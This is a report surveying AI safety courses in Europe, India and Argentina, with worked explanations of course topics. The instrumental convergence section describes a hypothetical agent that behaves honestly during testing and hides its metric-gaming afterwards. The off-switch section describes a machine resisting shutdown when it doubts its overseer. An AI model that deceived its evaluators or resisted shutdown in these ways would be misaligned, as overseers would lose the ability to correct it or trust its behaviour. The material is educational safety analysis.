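*IV130 Pros and Cons of Intelligent Systems* (2024), at Masaryk University in Brno, gives more attention to loss of control than most of the technical courses do. Its syllabus includes superintelligence, the "gorilla problem" (gorillas' survival now depends on a more intelligent species) and the "King Midas problem" (a machine may give people exactly what they asked for). The lecturer, Jiří Zlatuška, who translated Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI into Czech, also covers the off-switch problem that Roth teaches at Pennsylvania.

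Suppose a hospital's AI system wants to reschedule a day's operations. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the change is worth 4 to the hospital and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system instead lets a manager decide, and the manager always judges correctly, the good changes go ahead and the bad ones do not. That is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. In general, where u is the unknown value of acting and E is the average:

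E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

A machine that pursues the hospital's goals but is unsure what they are has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine is certain of the goals, and weakens if the manager makes mistakes. With an error rate of e, deferring is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which falls below 1 once the manager is wrong more than about 39% of the time. A machine that merely overestimated the manager's error rate would also resist.

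Students do not have to do such calculations for their marks. *IV130 Přínosy a rizika inteligentních systémů* (Zlatuška, 2024) requires two essays of 3,000 to 4,000 words each, one on a topic of the student's choice and its consequences for security, and the other on a topic from the course. According to the slides, the course does not aim to train people to build AI.

Social scientists teach *AI and Society* to machine learning students at the Czech Technical University in Prague. The course takes place at Charles University's Faculty of Social Sciences and is compulsory in one of the technical university's study plans. Its 12 topics mix the three framings more evenly than most courses do. They include robustness, fairness, the misuse of generative models, regulation and the use of voting theory to combine people's preferences in alignment.

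The last topic is the philosophical origins of the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Studying this history may not teach students how to test whether a model would resist being shut down, but it could help engineers notice which parts of the argument rest on evidence and which on older ideas about the end of the world.

### An imported curriculum in Estonia

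The University of Tartu's *Special Course in Machine Learning* followed an existing online alignment curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, as the first French seminar had followed a similar one. The university's Kairit Sirts ran it over Zoom in autumn 2023. Ten weeks of readings covered systems that learn the wrong goals, scalable oversight, interpretability and governance, and students spent the last four weeks on small projects.

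Each of the 14 seminars was worth seven points. Students earned three for bringing a question or discussion point, two for attending and two for speaking in the full group. A student who attended and prepared every week but never spoke in the full group would have earned 70 of the 98 points, just enough to pass. This scheme rewards steady reading, but a pass does not show whether the student understood the material.

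In autumn 2026, the University of Tartu offered a four-week online course instead of weekly seminars, which had a different label. *Advanced Trustworthy AI* (2026) teaches developers to make systems non-discriminatory, transparent and resilient. It has a different coordinator from the seminars, so the university may not have meant it to replace them.

The table compares the courses that have the fullest public descriptions, except those at Tübingen and Saarland. It includes no courses from Italy or Spain, but universities there may still teach the subject.

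| Course | Level or entry | Credits | Language | Main topics | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, AI Alignment | Prior course in language processing, reinforcement learning or neural networks | 9 | English description | Alignment methods and their limits | Project and six-page report |
| ETH Zurich, trustworthy AI | Introductory machine learning expected | Not on course page | English materials | Certification, privacy, watermarks, testing | Coding project and exam |
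| Czech Technical University, AI and Society | Master's | 6 | English | Robustness, alignment, fairness, regulation | Exam |
| Masaryk, Pros and Cons of Intelligent Systems | No formal prerequisites | 2, plus extra for completion | Czech | Intelligence, security, control | Two essays |
| Tartu, AI Safety | Machine learning helpful | Not on course page | English materials | Alignment, oversight, interpretability | Points for preparation and participation |

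### Why the teaching is mostly in English, and whom that leaves out

Most of these courses are for master's students because they assume knowledge that students acquire late in a bachelor's degree. Students would struggle to follow a lecture on reward hacking without knowing what a reward model is, or to certify a neural network without having trained one. Some courses are aimed at doctoral students, such as Chalmers' *AISec* (2026), a Swedish course on AI and security that gives them priority for its 20 places.

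English is the practical choice at that level because the papers are in English and many of the researchers and students come from abroad. Joint degrees are another reason. Radboud University's *Cyber Security and AI*, a Dutch master's specialisation taught entirely in English, takes part in a joint degree with other European universities, which could hardly work in Dutch. Sweden's Linköping University likewise opens its English-language course, *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, to exchange students. The course's Swedish title could mislead a translator, because *säkerhet* can mean either safety or security and *integritet* here means privacy.

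For students of other subjects, the prerequisites are probably a bigger obstacle than the language. The course has no formal entry requirement, but its credits are assigned to study areas in computing and machine learning. A law student in Tübingen who reads English easily may still be lost in the first exercise session. That student may one day have to decide who is liable when an AI agent follows instructions on a web page and leaks a passport number. They would need to know roughly why the agent followed the instructions, but not how to compute a gradient.

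Some courses, including Masaryk's, are open to students from other fields. In winter 2025–26, Charles University opened two social science courses to students taking an AI minor: *Artificial Intelligence and Security* and *Spojení člověk – umělá inteligence* ("The Human–AI Connection"). Both cover alignment, and the second also covers the risks of artificial general intelligence. In Poland, the Silesian University of Technology's *Wiarygodna Sztuczna Inteligencja* (2026) ("Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence") describes a Polish-language course on the legal, ethical and practical sides of AI. The course admits students with no background in machine learning.

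Local-language teaching may also reach younger students. The University of Rzeszów plans to teach *bezpieczeństwo AI*, a Polish-language course for third-year bachelor's students on an AI degree, in 2028–29. *Bezpieczeństwo*, like *anquan*, can mean safety or security.

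## India's national online course in responsible and safe AI

In summer 2024, 11,880 people enrolled in an Indian online course called Responsible & Safe AI Systems. The course is free to follow, and the lecturers recommend but do not require earlier study of machine learning. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a computer scientist at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, teaches it with Balaraman Ravindran and Arun Rajkumar of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. Ravindran's research centre, CeRAI, also seems to have some connection with India's national AI safety institute, because its website has a nearly empty page titled *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*.

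The online course grew out of campus teaching. Kumaraguru had recently taught a full-credit course of the same name at IIIT Hyderabad, according to BriefRead's *Introduction*, a machine-generated summary of the first online lecture. The campus course has continued, and IIIT Hyderabad's *RSAI Course Materials* includes student projects from spring 2026.

### How NPTEL turns a video course into credit

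The course belongs to the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL), which India's education ministry funds. Lecturers at the Indian Institutes of Technology and other leading institutes teach the programme's courses online, and students elsewhere can take them alongside their ordinary degrees. Loyola College's *NPTEL-SWAYAM* (2025), a notice to its students and staff, gives the number of courses as 925 for the second half of 2025.

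The lectures and weekly assignments are free to anyone. To earn a certificate, students must take a supervised exam in person at a designated centre. The exam fee is 1,000 rupees, and Careers360's *NPTEL Exams July 2025* (2025) reports a 50% discount for candidates from reserved categories, the disadvantaged groups for whom India sets aside places in education. By comparison, IITM CODE's *Responsible AI Tour*, a course for managers that Ravindran helps to teach, costs 20,000 rupees plus tax.

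*Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) has 12 weekly assignments, of which each student's best eight count. The assignments are worth 25 marks and the exam 75. To earn a certificate, a student needs at least 40% in each part, so a student with full marks on every assignment and 39% in the exam would fail with a total of 54. A student could skip eight of the 12 assignments and still pass that part, because four perfect scores and four zeros average 50%.

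NPTEL recommends that colleges grant three or four credits for the certificate, but each college decides whether to do so. Students must first link their enrolment to their college, and Loyola warns that anyone who misses this step will not appear among its students. They also need an identification number from APAAR, the national register of academic records. SRSVM Kamarpukur (2026), another college, tells students that their name, date of birth and gender must match that register for the credit to transfer.

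Siddaganga Institute of Technology (SIT), an engineering college in Karnataka, offers the course as an online elective for final-year students in two of its degrees. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026) lists it for AI and machine learning, and *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIDS* (2026) lists it for AI and data science. Students can choose ethical hacking or graphics processors instead, so they can graduate in AI without studying AI safety.

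### The twelve weeks

Kumaraguru and colleagues planned the 2024 course in two-week blocks.

| Weeks | Main topics |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Recent progress in AI; bias, toxic output and adversarial examples; misuse and "rogue" general AI; principles of responsible AI |
| 3–4 | Poisoned data; explanations of model outputs; interpretability and its critics |
| 5–6 | Privacy and fairness |
| 7–8 | Tools for measuring bias and explaining predictions; Indian, European and American rules; artificial general intelligence, power-seeking and deception |
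| 9–10 | AI in law, health care and education; policy |
| 11–12 | Panel discussions, conversations with prominent guests and a recorded discussion of research papers |

The security, responsibility and alignment framings all appear in the first two weeks of the course, which also cover attacks on Go programs that play better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained a program that regularly beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by exploiting one particular blind spot. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. The example is useful in a mixed course because it shows that a very capable system can still fail badly, which matters under any framing.

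The course's breadth is most useful where a legal question depends on a technical one. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, after which an organisation generally has to erase it. If a hospital has trained a model on 100,000 patients' records and one patient withdraws consent, deleting the record is easy, but the model may still carry traces of it. Retraining the model without that record would remove them, but the hospital would have to repeat the whole training run.

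Machine unlearning research looks for ways to remove data's influence from a model with less computation than full retraining. The hospital could have divided the records into 20 parts at the start, trained a separate model on each and let the 20 models vote. To remove one patient's record, it would then have to retrain only one model, on about 5,000 records, though each model might be less accurate because it has seen less data. A lawyer can argue about whether the Act covers a model's parameters, but needs an engineer to establish what information remains in them. Kumaraguru is well placed to teach this. *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, 2024), a set of slides for a research networking event, lists unlearning, bias and privacy as current research.

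SHAP, one of the explanation tools in weeks seven and eight, divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. For example, a model might put the average patient's risk of returning to hospital at 10%. Knowing only a patient's age raises the estimate to 20%, knowing only that the patient has diabetes raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 30%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 13. Diabetes adds 4 or 10, so it gets 7. The two shares add up to the full rise of 20 points. They explain only the model's estimate, so a doctor would be wrong to read them as causes of a patient's return to hospital.

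The same two weeks also have to cover audits, informed consent, the future of work, data law, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), power-seeking and deception. The plan doesn't show how long each topic gets. It also doesn't mention RLHF or scalable oversight, although BriefRead's summary lists the alignment problem among the topics.

The course materials that include the spring 2026 campus projects are closer to those of an alignment course. IIIT Hyderabad divides them into four modules, on capabilities and risks, adversarial robustness, transparency, and artificial general intelligence. Privacy and fairness have no module of their own. The materials also link to SPAR and MATS, two programmes in which newcomers do AI safety research with a mentor.

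### Instrumental convergence

The 2024 plan puts power-seeking and deception under the heading "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps. One AI agent might aim to reduce leaks from a city's water pipes, and another to raise a school's exam results. Both could achieve more with extra money and computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

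Deception can follow from the same reasoning. Suppose the first agent has learned to reduce the number of *reported* leaks. If its developers noticed, they would retrain it, and it would then do less to achieve its present goal. It therefore has a reason to repair pipes honestly during testing and discard leak reports afterwards.

MIT's *Week 4*, a reading list on threats from AI, includes three standard sources for the argument, by Steve Omohundro (2008), Nick Bostrom (2012) and Joe Carlsmith (2022). Students often object that machines don't want anything. Rachel's student research project, *Disentangling Fiction from Frameworks*, similarly argues that AI has no desires or survival instinct of its own. This doesn't quite answer the argument, which doesn't depend on AI having such an instinct. The water agent would avoid being switched off because it has pipes to mend, much as a driver avoids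 running out of petrol in order to reach a destination.

A better objection is that developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and nine by staying on. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. But if training made the "off" outcome 81 times as likely to be the favourite as any one of the others, the chance that the agent would accept being switched off would be 81/(81 + 9), which is also 90%.

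The counting argument therefore gives a reason for concern about goals that nobody has deliberately shaped, but it applies much less to goals that training has shaped well. Mathematicians have proved more general versions, but a reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* (2022) doubted that many people who praise such theorems know which environments they apply to. The off-switch calculation from the Brno course describes a machine that has a goal but still has a reason to defer to people. Much of the disagreement is about whether training will reliably produce such machines, and we can learn more about that by testing trained systems than by counting outcomes.

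### How many people passed

Of the 11,880 people who enrolled in 2024, 5,114 (43%) registered for the exam, an unusually high share. According to Careers360's *NPTEL Certification Success Rate*, about 15.8 million people had enrolled in NPTEL courses by the end of 2021, and only about 10% of them had registered for an exam. The share was probably higher in 2024 because many of the students needed the credits, although changes in NPTEL since 2021 may also have contributed.

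Almost certainly, 5,335 people earned a certificate in Responsible & Safe AI Systems in the July–October 2025 run. The best evidence is that number, printed without a label on two certificates from the run (NPTEL, 2025; NPTEL, 2025). The certificates have different holders and different marks, so the number must describe the course and not the student. An older certificate for a management course (NPTEL, 2023) labels a similar figure as the total number of candidates certified in that course. For comparison, the figure on a certificate from a general AI course in the same term is 6,785 (NPTEL, 2025).

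More people thus passed in 2025 than had registered for the exam in 2024, so the number of exam candidates must have grown. The pass rate is still unknown because the 2025 registration figure isn't public. Across all NPTEL courses up to 2021, about 57% of those who registered for an exam earned a certificate. That rate would have produced about 2,900 certificates in 2024, but it is old and covers every subject. According to Careers360, only about 1.35 million of the 1.57 million people who registered sat an exam, which means about two-thirds of those who sat one passed. The same article therefore overstates the failures when it concludes that nearly half of dedicated exam-takers fail.

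It is unclear whether the online course ran again in 2026, but SIT's 2026 syllabuses still include it, which suggests that the college expected it to be available. When NPTEL repeats a course, it may let people who missed or failed the earlier exam try again, as it did for another course, according to its *Exam Registration is open now for Jan 2026 courses*.

### What an exam for thousands can test

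The number of students limits how the course can assess them. If each of the 5,114 people registered in 2024 had written a short report that took 20 minutes to mark, the marking would have taken about 1,700 hours, or about five months of full-time work for the two teaching assistants IIIT Hyderabad lists for that run. The public course description doesn't give the format of the exam questions, but NPTEL exams usually rely on questions that a computer can mark.

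Such questions can test more than definitions. Suppose a bank's model assesses 100 loan applicants from cities and 100 from villages. Among the city applicants, 60 would repay, and the model approves 54 of them and 6 of the other 40. Among the village applicants, 40 would repay, and it approves 36 of them and 9 of the other 60. A student could calculate that the model approves 60% of city applicants and 45% of village applicants, but that in both groups it approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not.

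A computer can mark all of those percentages, but it is much worse at marking an answer to the next question, whether the bank should use the model. In a good answer, a student might ask why fewer villagers would repay, or whether the bank's repayment records are themselves biased. Practical skill is also hard to test this way. A student may know what a linear probe is without being able to train one, or to notice that it has learned to detect the topic of a sentence instead of its truth.

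The pass mark is low, too. If every question had four options and no penalty for wrong answers, a student who knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40% on average. If the questions were spread evenly over the six blocks, a student who got every question on weeks seven and eight wrong could still score 83%. A certificate therefore doesn't show that its holder understands instrumental convergence. The marks on the two 2025 certificates also suggest that the assignments are easy, or easy to get help with, though the sample is very small. One holder scored 95% on the assignments and 61% in the exam, and the other scored 89% and 45%.

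Students need smaller groups to study the subject in more depth. The campus course at IIIT Hyderabad includes projects. ACM India, the Indian branch of an international computing society, scheduled a two-week residential summer school at IIT Madras for June 2024, the month before the online course began, for students who wanted to do advanced research on the subject (ACM India, 2024). A college that grants credit for the online course could add a short oral exam, which is feasible for one lecturer with 30 students but not for two assistants with 5,000.

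I still think the large course is worthwhile. Kumaraguru and colleagues name Infosys, Wipro and TCS, three of India's biggest software employers, among the companies likely to value it. An engineer at one of them who remembers only that training data can be poisoned, or that a model can be accurate on average but unfair to villagers, may ask a useful question before a system goes live. About 82 times as many people earned the Indian certificate in a single term as took Harvard's first AI safety course, which had 65 students.

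## Campus courses at Indian institutes of technology

Lecturers at Indian campuses can set work that would be impossible to mark for the thousands of people on the national online course. In spring 2026, IIT Kharagpur (2026), in West Bengal, taught an AI safety course with two programming assignments. Students originally had 12 days for the first assignment, but the lecturers extended the deadline twice, to a total of 23 days. The assignments counted for 25% of the marks, the mid-semester and end-of-semester exams for 30% each, and attendance, which the lecturers checked at random, for 15%.

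The syllabus has 17 topics. It starts with how language models work and how to adapt them efficiently, then covers RLHF, jailbreaks, unlearning, interpretability and scalable oversight. It ends with superalignment (aligning systems far more capable than people) and the "AI alignment paradox", the argument that the better a model distinguishes good behaviour from bad, the easier it is for someone to turn it towards the bad. The course description also mentions norms and policies, but none of the 17 topics covers them.

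IIT Palakkad, in Kerala, teaches a three-credit course called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Its 42 hours are divided into nine each on fairness, privacy, and interpretability and explanation; six each on introductory material and case studies such as hiring or medical diagnosis; and three on ethics and accountability. The privacy hours include federated learning, which lets hospitals, for example, train a shared model without exchanging patient records. The course doesn't cover RLHF or scalable oversight.

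A Palakkad student should be able to measure whether a model that ranks job applicants favours men, correct the bias and estimate how much the correction reduces accuracy. A Kharagpur student should be able to change the behaviour of a chatbot that insults people. The courses also come from different periods. Palakkad's ran in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and its last listed run was in 2023, so its lack of alignment topics may reflect its age as much as its framing.

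Kharagpur, too, still teaches fairness. Animesh Mukherjee, one of the two AI safety instructors, taught a separate course, *AI and Ethics* (2026), in the same semester. It covered fair classification, ranking and recommendation. The timetables don't clash, so a student could have taken both.

### Task vectors

Five of Kharagpur's 17 topics concern ways to change a model, or steer its answers, after its main training. One of them is task vectors, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes those numbers. The task vector τ is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it:

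τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

The number λ sets how much of the difference to add. If λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. If λ is negative, the model moves away from whatever the fine-tuning taught it. To make a chatbot more polite, a developer can therefore train a copy to be abusive and subtract what changed.

Suppose a model has only two weights, (0.5, 0.8). The first controls how readily it insults people, and the second how well it handles informal language. Fine-tuning on abusive forum posts changes the weights to (0.9, 1.0), so the task vector is (0.4, 0.2). Subtracting all of it from the original weights gives (0.1, 0.6), and subtracting half gives (0.3, 0.7).

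Full subtraction cuts the insult weight from 0.5 to 0.1, as the developer wanted, but it also cuts the other weight from 0.8 to 0.6. Abusive posts tend to be informal, so the fine-tuning taught insults and informal language together, and the subtraction removes some of both. The new model is more polite but worse at understanding a teenager's text messages.

In the original experiments, this side effect looked small. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and compared several ways of making it less toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

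| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |

The last model produced no toxic text because it could no longer produce any sensible text. Subtracting the task vector worked far better, and it takes no further training once the vector exists.

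Later results are less encouraging. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) subtracted toxic vectors from a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. One toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3, but another fell only from 79.1 to 73.1, and the average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning dropped from 35.9 to 31.5. They attribute these problems to overlap, as in the two-weight example, so they compare the toxic vector with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning and subtract only the part that is not shared. If fine-tuning on friendly chat messages gave the vector (0, 0.3), the change in the second weight would not be specific to abuse. Subtracting only the rest, (0.4, 0), would give (0.1, 0.8), which is polite and still good at informal language. On the real model, this approach cut the two toxicity scores to 5.9 and 32.1 and kept the average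 on the other tests above 34.

Besides overlap, another difficulty is that real weights each affect more than one ability. Suppose a third ability depends on the product of the two weights, which starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Adding the task vector raises it by 0.50, to 0.90, but subtracting the same vector lowers it by only 0.34, to 0.06. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), such interactions can produce behaviour that simple addition does not predict.

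In a test on simulated robots, Wang, Guo and colleagues (*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, 2026) took a model with ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted each skill in turn. The subtraction failed to remove three skills. Removing either of two others destroyed all the robot's other skills. Removing each of the remaining five did less damage. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each removed skill from new starting positions, but its other skills kept only 52% of their earlier success rate on average, and only 4% after one of the five edits.

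Repeated subtraction makes things worse, which matters if people keep asking a company to delete their data. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that requests often concern similar material, so a model may have partly forgotten the second batch before the company starts removing it. In the toy model, subtracting (0.4, 0.2) a second time would give (−0.3, 0.4), even though the first subtraction had already removed most of the abuse. The team's method adjusts the strength of each removal and limits which weights it changes, and they report that it kept over 95% of the model's general ability.

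Subtraction may also leave the knowledge in the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning methods tend either to damage the model badly or to leave knowledge that a prompt can recover by emphasising the right keywords. Wang, Guo and colleagues likewise think their robot edits probably hid the skills rather than erased them. Subtraction may therefore be good enough for making a rude chatbot more polite, but it would be a poor way to meet a patient's request to erase a medical record. Anyone who has both the edited weights and the task vector can add the vector back, which is a simple case of the paradox at the end of the Kharagpur syllabus.

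Students can try all this on a small model. If they only had to lower the toxicity score for an assignment, they would learn the wrong lesson, because the damage shows up in abilities that the score doesn't measure.

### Managers and officials at IIT Madras

IIT Madras set up its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) in May 2023 with $1 million from Google, according to a press release (IIT Madras, 2023). The centre does research on responsible AI and planned to build datasets specific to India. It describes itself on its website as "fast becoming the standard body" for recommending guidelines in the country.

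Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre and co-teaches the national online course, also teaches the Responsible AI Tour, a two-week course for people who make policy or other high-level decisions in the AI industry. He teaches it with Krishna Ravi Srinivas, an adjunct professor at a law university in Hyderabad. In October 2024, the second group watched recorded lectures released on Fridays and joined live sessions on Saturdays, according to IIT Madras' *Responsible AI* (2024).

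The first week covers AI failures and the principles of responsible AI, and the second covers audits, tools for measuring bias, and the law, including India's data protection act. IITM CODE lists prompt injection and hallucination among the failures, but not deception or loss of control. The certificate has three grades: "successfully completed" for participants who score 75% across assignments, quizzes and attendance, "completed" for those who score 50%, and "participated" for those who score 25%.

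In December 2025, the centre announced a programme with Google to teach government officials how to assess AI products before buying them, according to Careers360's *IIT Madras, Google launch AI capacity-building course for government officials*.

Ravindran explained the reasons for such training in a talk that Kumar summarises in *Responsible Computing*. Children may no longer need the exact syntax of a programming language, Ravindran said, but they will need the core ideas of programming to direct AI tools well, and people in other fields will need a basic grasp of their own subject. Ravindran also wanted engineers and lawmakers to understand each other better, and gave the example of a government advisory on watermarking AI-generated content. Many experts said it wouldn't work well, and the government withdrew it within days.

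The talk makes a good case for teaching officials some engineering and engineers some law, but two weeks may not be enough. A manager can learn in that time to ask whether anyone has tested a hiring model for bias, but will probably still need someone else to judge the answer.

### Delhi, Bombay, Kanpur and Bengaluru

In early 2026, Keswani's responsible AI course at IIT Delhi, *Special Topics in AI*, spent two of its 14 weeks on alignment. The required reading included the English-language survey by the Peking University group behind the RICE principles, and one optional reading was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. A class project counted for about half the marks, weekly assignments for about 30% and participation for 20%.

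IIT Bombay's course that spring was a research seminar on robustness, privacy and fairness. In *Advances in Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Bhagoji (2026) had students discuss papers in assigned roles. One student argued for accepting the paper at a conference and another for rejecting it. A third traced the older work behind it and looked for newer work that contradicted it, and a fourth proposed follow-up research. A fifth played a researcher from the early 2000s and said what they found most surprising. Presentations counted for 40% of the marks and a project for 30%, and a publishable paper earned full project marks. Two sessions were on jailbreaks and two on safety alignment, but most of the course would fit the security or responsibility framing.

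Ray Chowdhury's *Ethics in AI* proposes a course at IIT Kanpur with 14 lectures of 50 minutes, three of them on alignment methods such as RLHF. Saha's *AI Ethics* proposed much the same course in May 2026. Neither proposal form records a decision, so the course may not have run.

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru has a training programme for college teachers, *AI Research Foundations* (2026), that includes responsible machine learning and bias in datasets. Prathosh A P, an IISc professor, also teaches a generative AI course for IIT Madras's online degree, with one week on alignment methods. Neither is a safety course. IIIT Delhi may also teach AI safety, but a public syllabus for a dedicated course is hard to find.

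### What is Indian about the syllabuses

None of the topics in IIT Kharagpur's AI safety syllabus mentions India, and its definition of the field comes from Helen Toner, an Australian policy researcher who works in Washington. This hardly matters for much of the material, since techniques such as subtracting a task vector work the same way everywhere.

Mukherjee's own research, which the syllabus doesn't mention, suggests that language and culture matter more for testing a model. *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk Mukherjee gave in 2025, described harmful answers that models gave to questions set in particular cultures, about 11 in all. In another project, Mukherjee's group steered models with a separate vector for each language and cut the success rate of attacks from around 60% to around 10%. A developer who tested only in English could miss such failures. If Mukherjee includes this work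 in the lectures, the course is more specific to India than its public outline suggests.

Teaching material on fairness transfers less easily between countries. Kharagpur's ethics course includes ProPublica's investigation of software used in the United States to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its students also study fairness in food delivery, which would suit Indian cities, though the outline doesn't say where the data come from. Palakkad's outline names no Indian cases. Kanpur's three policy lectures include American presidential elections, the EU's AI law and what is probably a misspelling of India's data protection act.

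Keswani's Delhi course has the most material on India. Two of the 16 required readings for the first ten weeks are about the country. One is on gender bias in language models, and the other is on why Western ideas of algorithmic fairness fit India badly. Optional readings cover caste and rural health workers' views on explanations from AI.

An imported auditing method can miss caste discrimination. To compare a bank's approval rates by group, an auditor has to know each applicant's group, but the bank may not record caste. A model can still learn to disadvantage some castes, because surnames, villages and home languages can reveal caste, and the lack of caste records makes the harm harder to measure. Ravindran argues more broadly that India has to consider caste, religion and language where American researchers might concentrate on race.

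Keswani also sets aside a week for social welfare, where small error rates can do a lot of harm. Suppose a state uses a model to find fraudulent ration cards among a million households, and 1% of the cards are fraudulent. If the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 9,000 fraudulent cards and 19,800 valid ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged households have done nothing wrong, and if the state stops their rations before checking, they may go hungry while they appeal.

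Many of those families would need to appeal in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or another Indian language. The campus courses and the national course that Kumaraguru and colleagues teach are in English, and none seems to have a version in an Indian language.

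## Argentina, Brazil and other Latin American countries

Sergio Abriola, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA), wanted the university's 2023 winter school to include an introduction to AI safety. The school offers one-week, 15-hour courses to graduate and advanced undergraduate students. Abriola wrote in an online call for a teacher that he hoped the course would attract promising local students and researchers to the field. According to Barenbaum's *ECI 2023* (2022), the school was then inviting proposals from all areas of computing, with a deadline of 28 November 2022.

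The Universidad de Buenos Aires' winter school in computing had no course on AI safety in 2023. Its nine courses ranged from data structures to the 3D reconstruction of people from photographs, according to the university's *Una escuela de invierno que marca el rumbo de la computación académica* (2023). Perhaps nobody proposed a safety course, or the organisers preferred other proposals. The school doesn't pay its lecturers a fee, which may make it harder to find a specialist in a small field. The 2026 school had courses on generative AI and building AI agents, but again none on safety, according to the university's *Una escuela de invierno referente en Computación* (2026).

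### The course that UBA approved

Abriola later designed a much longer course, *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* ("Modern Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence Safety"), which the council of UBA's science faculty approved on 14 February 2024. Under Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Resolución Consejo Directivo* (2024), it is a 64-hour postgraduate course worth up to three points towards a doctorate, and Abriola was to teach it in the first term of 2024. The Turing Seminar in France, by comparison, has 12 hours of lectures.

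It is unclear whether the course ran in 2025 or 2026. The approval lasts five years unless the programme, hours or fee change, so Abriola could have taught it in both years without asking the council again. A later programme, *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety*, which Abriola apparently posted in December 2024, has the same topics but no term or timetable, and may have been for 2025. Even for 2024, the public evidence shows that the university planned and approved the course, but not how many students took it.

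Neither document explains how Abriola assesses students. Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Plan de Estudios Lic. Cs Computacion* (2025) requires 16 credits of optional subjects for the computing degree, but the council's decision mentions only doctoral points, so it is also uncertain whether undergraduates can earn credit.

The faculty scheduled an introductory public talk by Abriola, "Artificial Intelligences: Goals, Behaviour and Safety", for its computing week in September 2026. Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Semana de la Computación y Ciencias de Datos* (2026) lists recent serious incidents, monitoring and control among the talk's topics. The course's reading list stops in 2023, so the talk was probably more up to date than the published syllabus.

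### Goals that training did not intend

The syllabus is unusually close to the alignment literature. It starts with machine learning and language models, then turns to the goals that AI systems might acquire, followed by shutdown, containment, scalable oversight, interpretability and governance. The ten readings, all in English, include Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on instrumental convergence and the study of reward models that students also read at Saarland.

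According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI system capable of running a port could, in principle, have the goal of moving the cranes as often as possible. More intelligence would help it find ways to move them, but would not by itself give it the goal of handling the cargo well. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely training is to produce such a goal.

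A model might acquire an unintended goal by becoming a mesa-optimiser. During training, a base optimiser, usually gradient descent, searches for parameters that score well. If the resulting model also searches for ways to reach some goal, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who also want other things and invented contraception.

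*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on the reading list, gives an example of the problem. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not have told them apart from the score. The program was not necessarily a mesa-optimiser, since it may have followed a habit without searching for a plan. A program can therefore learn a wrong goal even if mesa-optimisers turn out to be rare.

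The syllabus also covers oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can change the world, even though limiting a system to answers seems a natural way to contain it. For example, a bank might ask an oracle what share of its customers will withdraw their savings next week. If the bank publishes a forecast of 5%, customers stay calm and 5% withdraw, but if it publishes a forecast of 60%, they panic and 60% withdraw. Both forecasts come true, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

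One proposed solution is a counterfactual oracle. In a few randomly chosen weeks, a device hides the forecast from everyone, and the developers reward the oracle only for its accuracy in those weeks. Only 5% of customers withdraw when there is no panic, so a hidden forecast of 60% would be wrong, and the oracle learns to answer 5%. However, the bank gets no forecast in the hidden weeks, and the oracle predicts only what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That is useful for a flood warning, where a city wants to know how many people would drown if nobody moved, but less useful when the bank wants to know how customers will react to the forecast itself.

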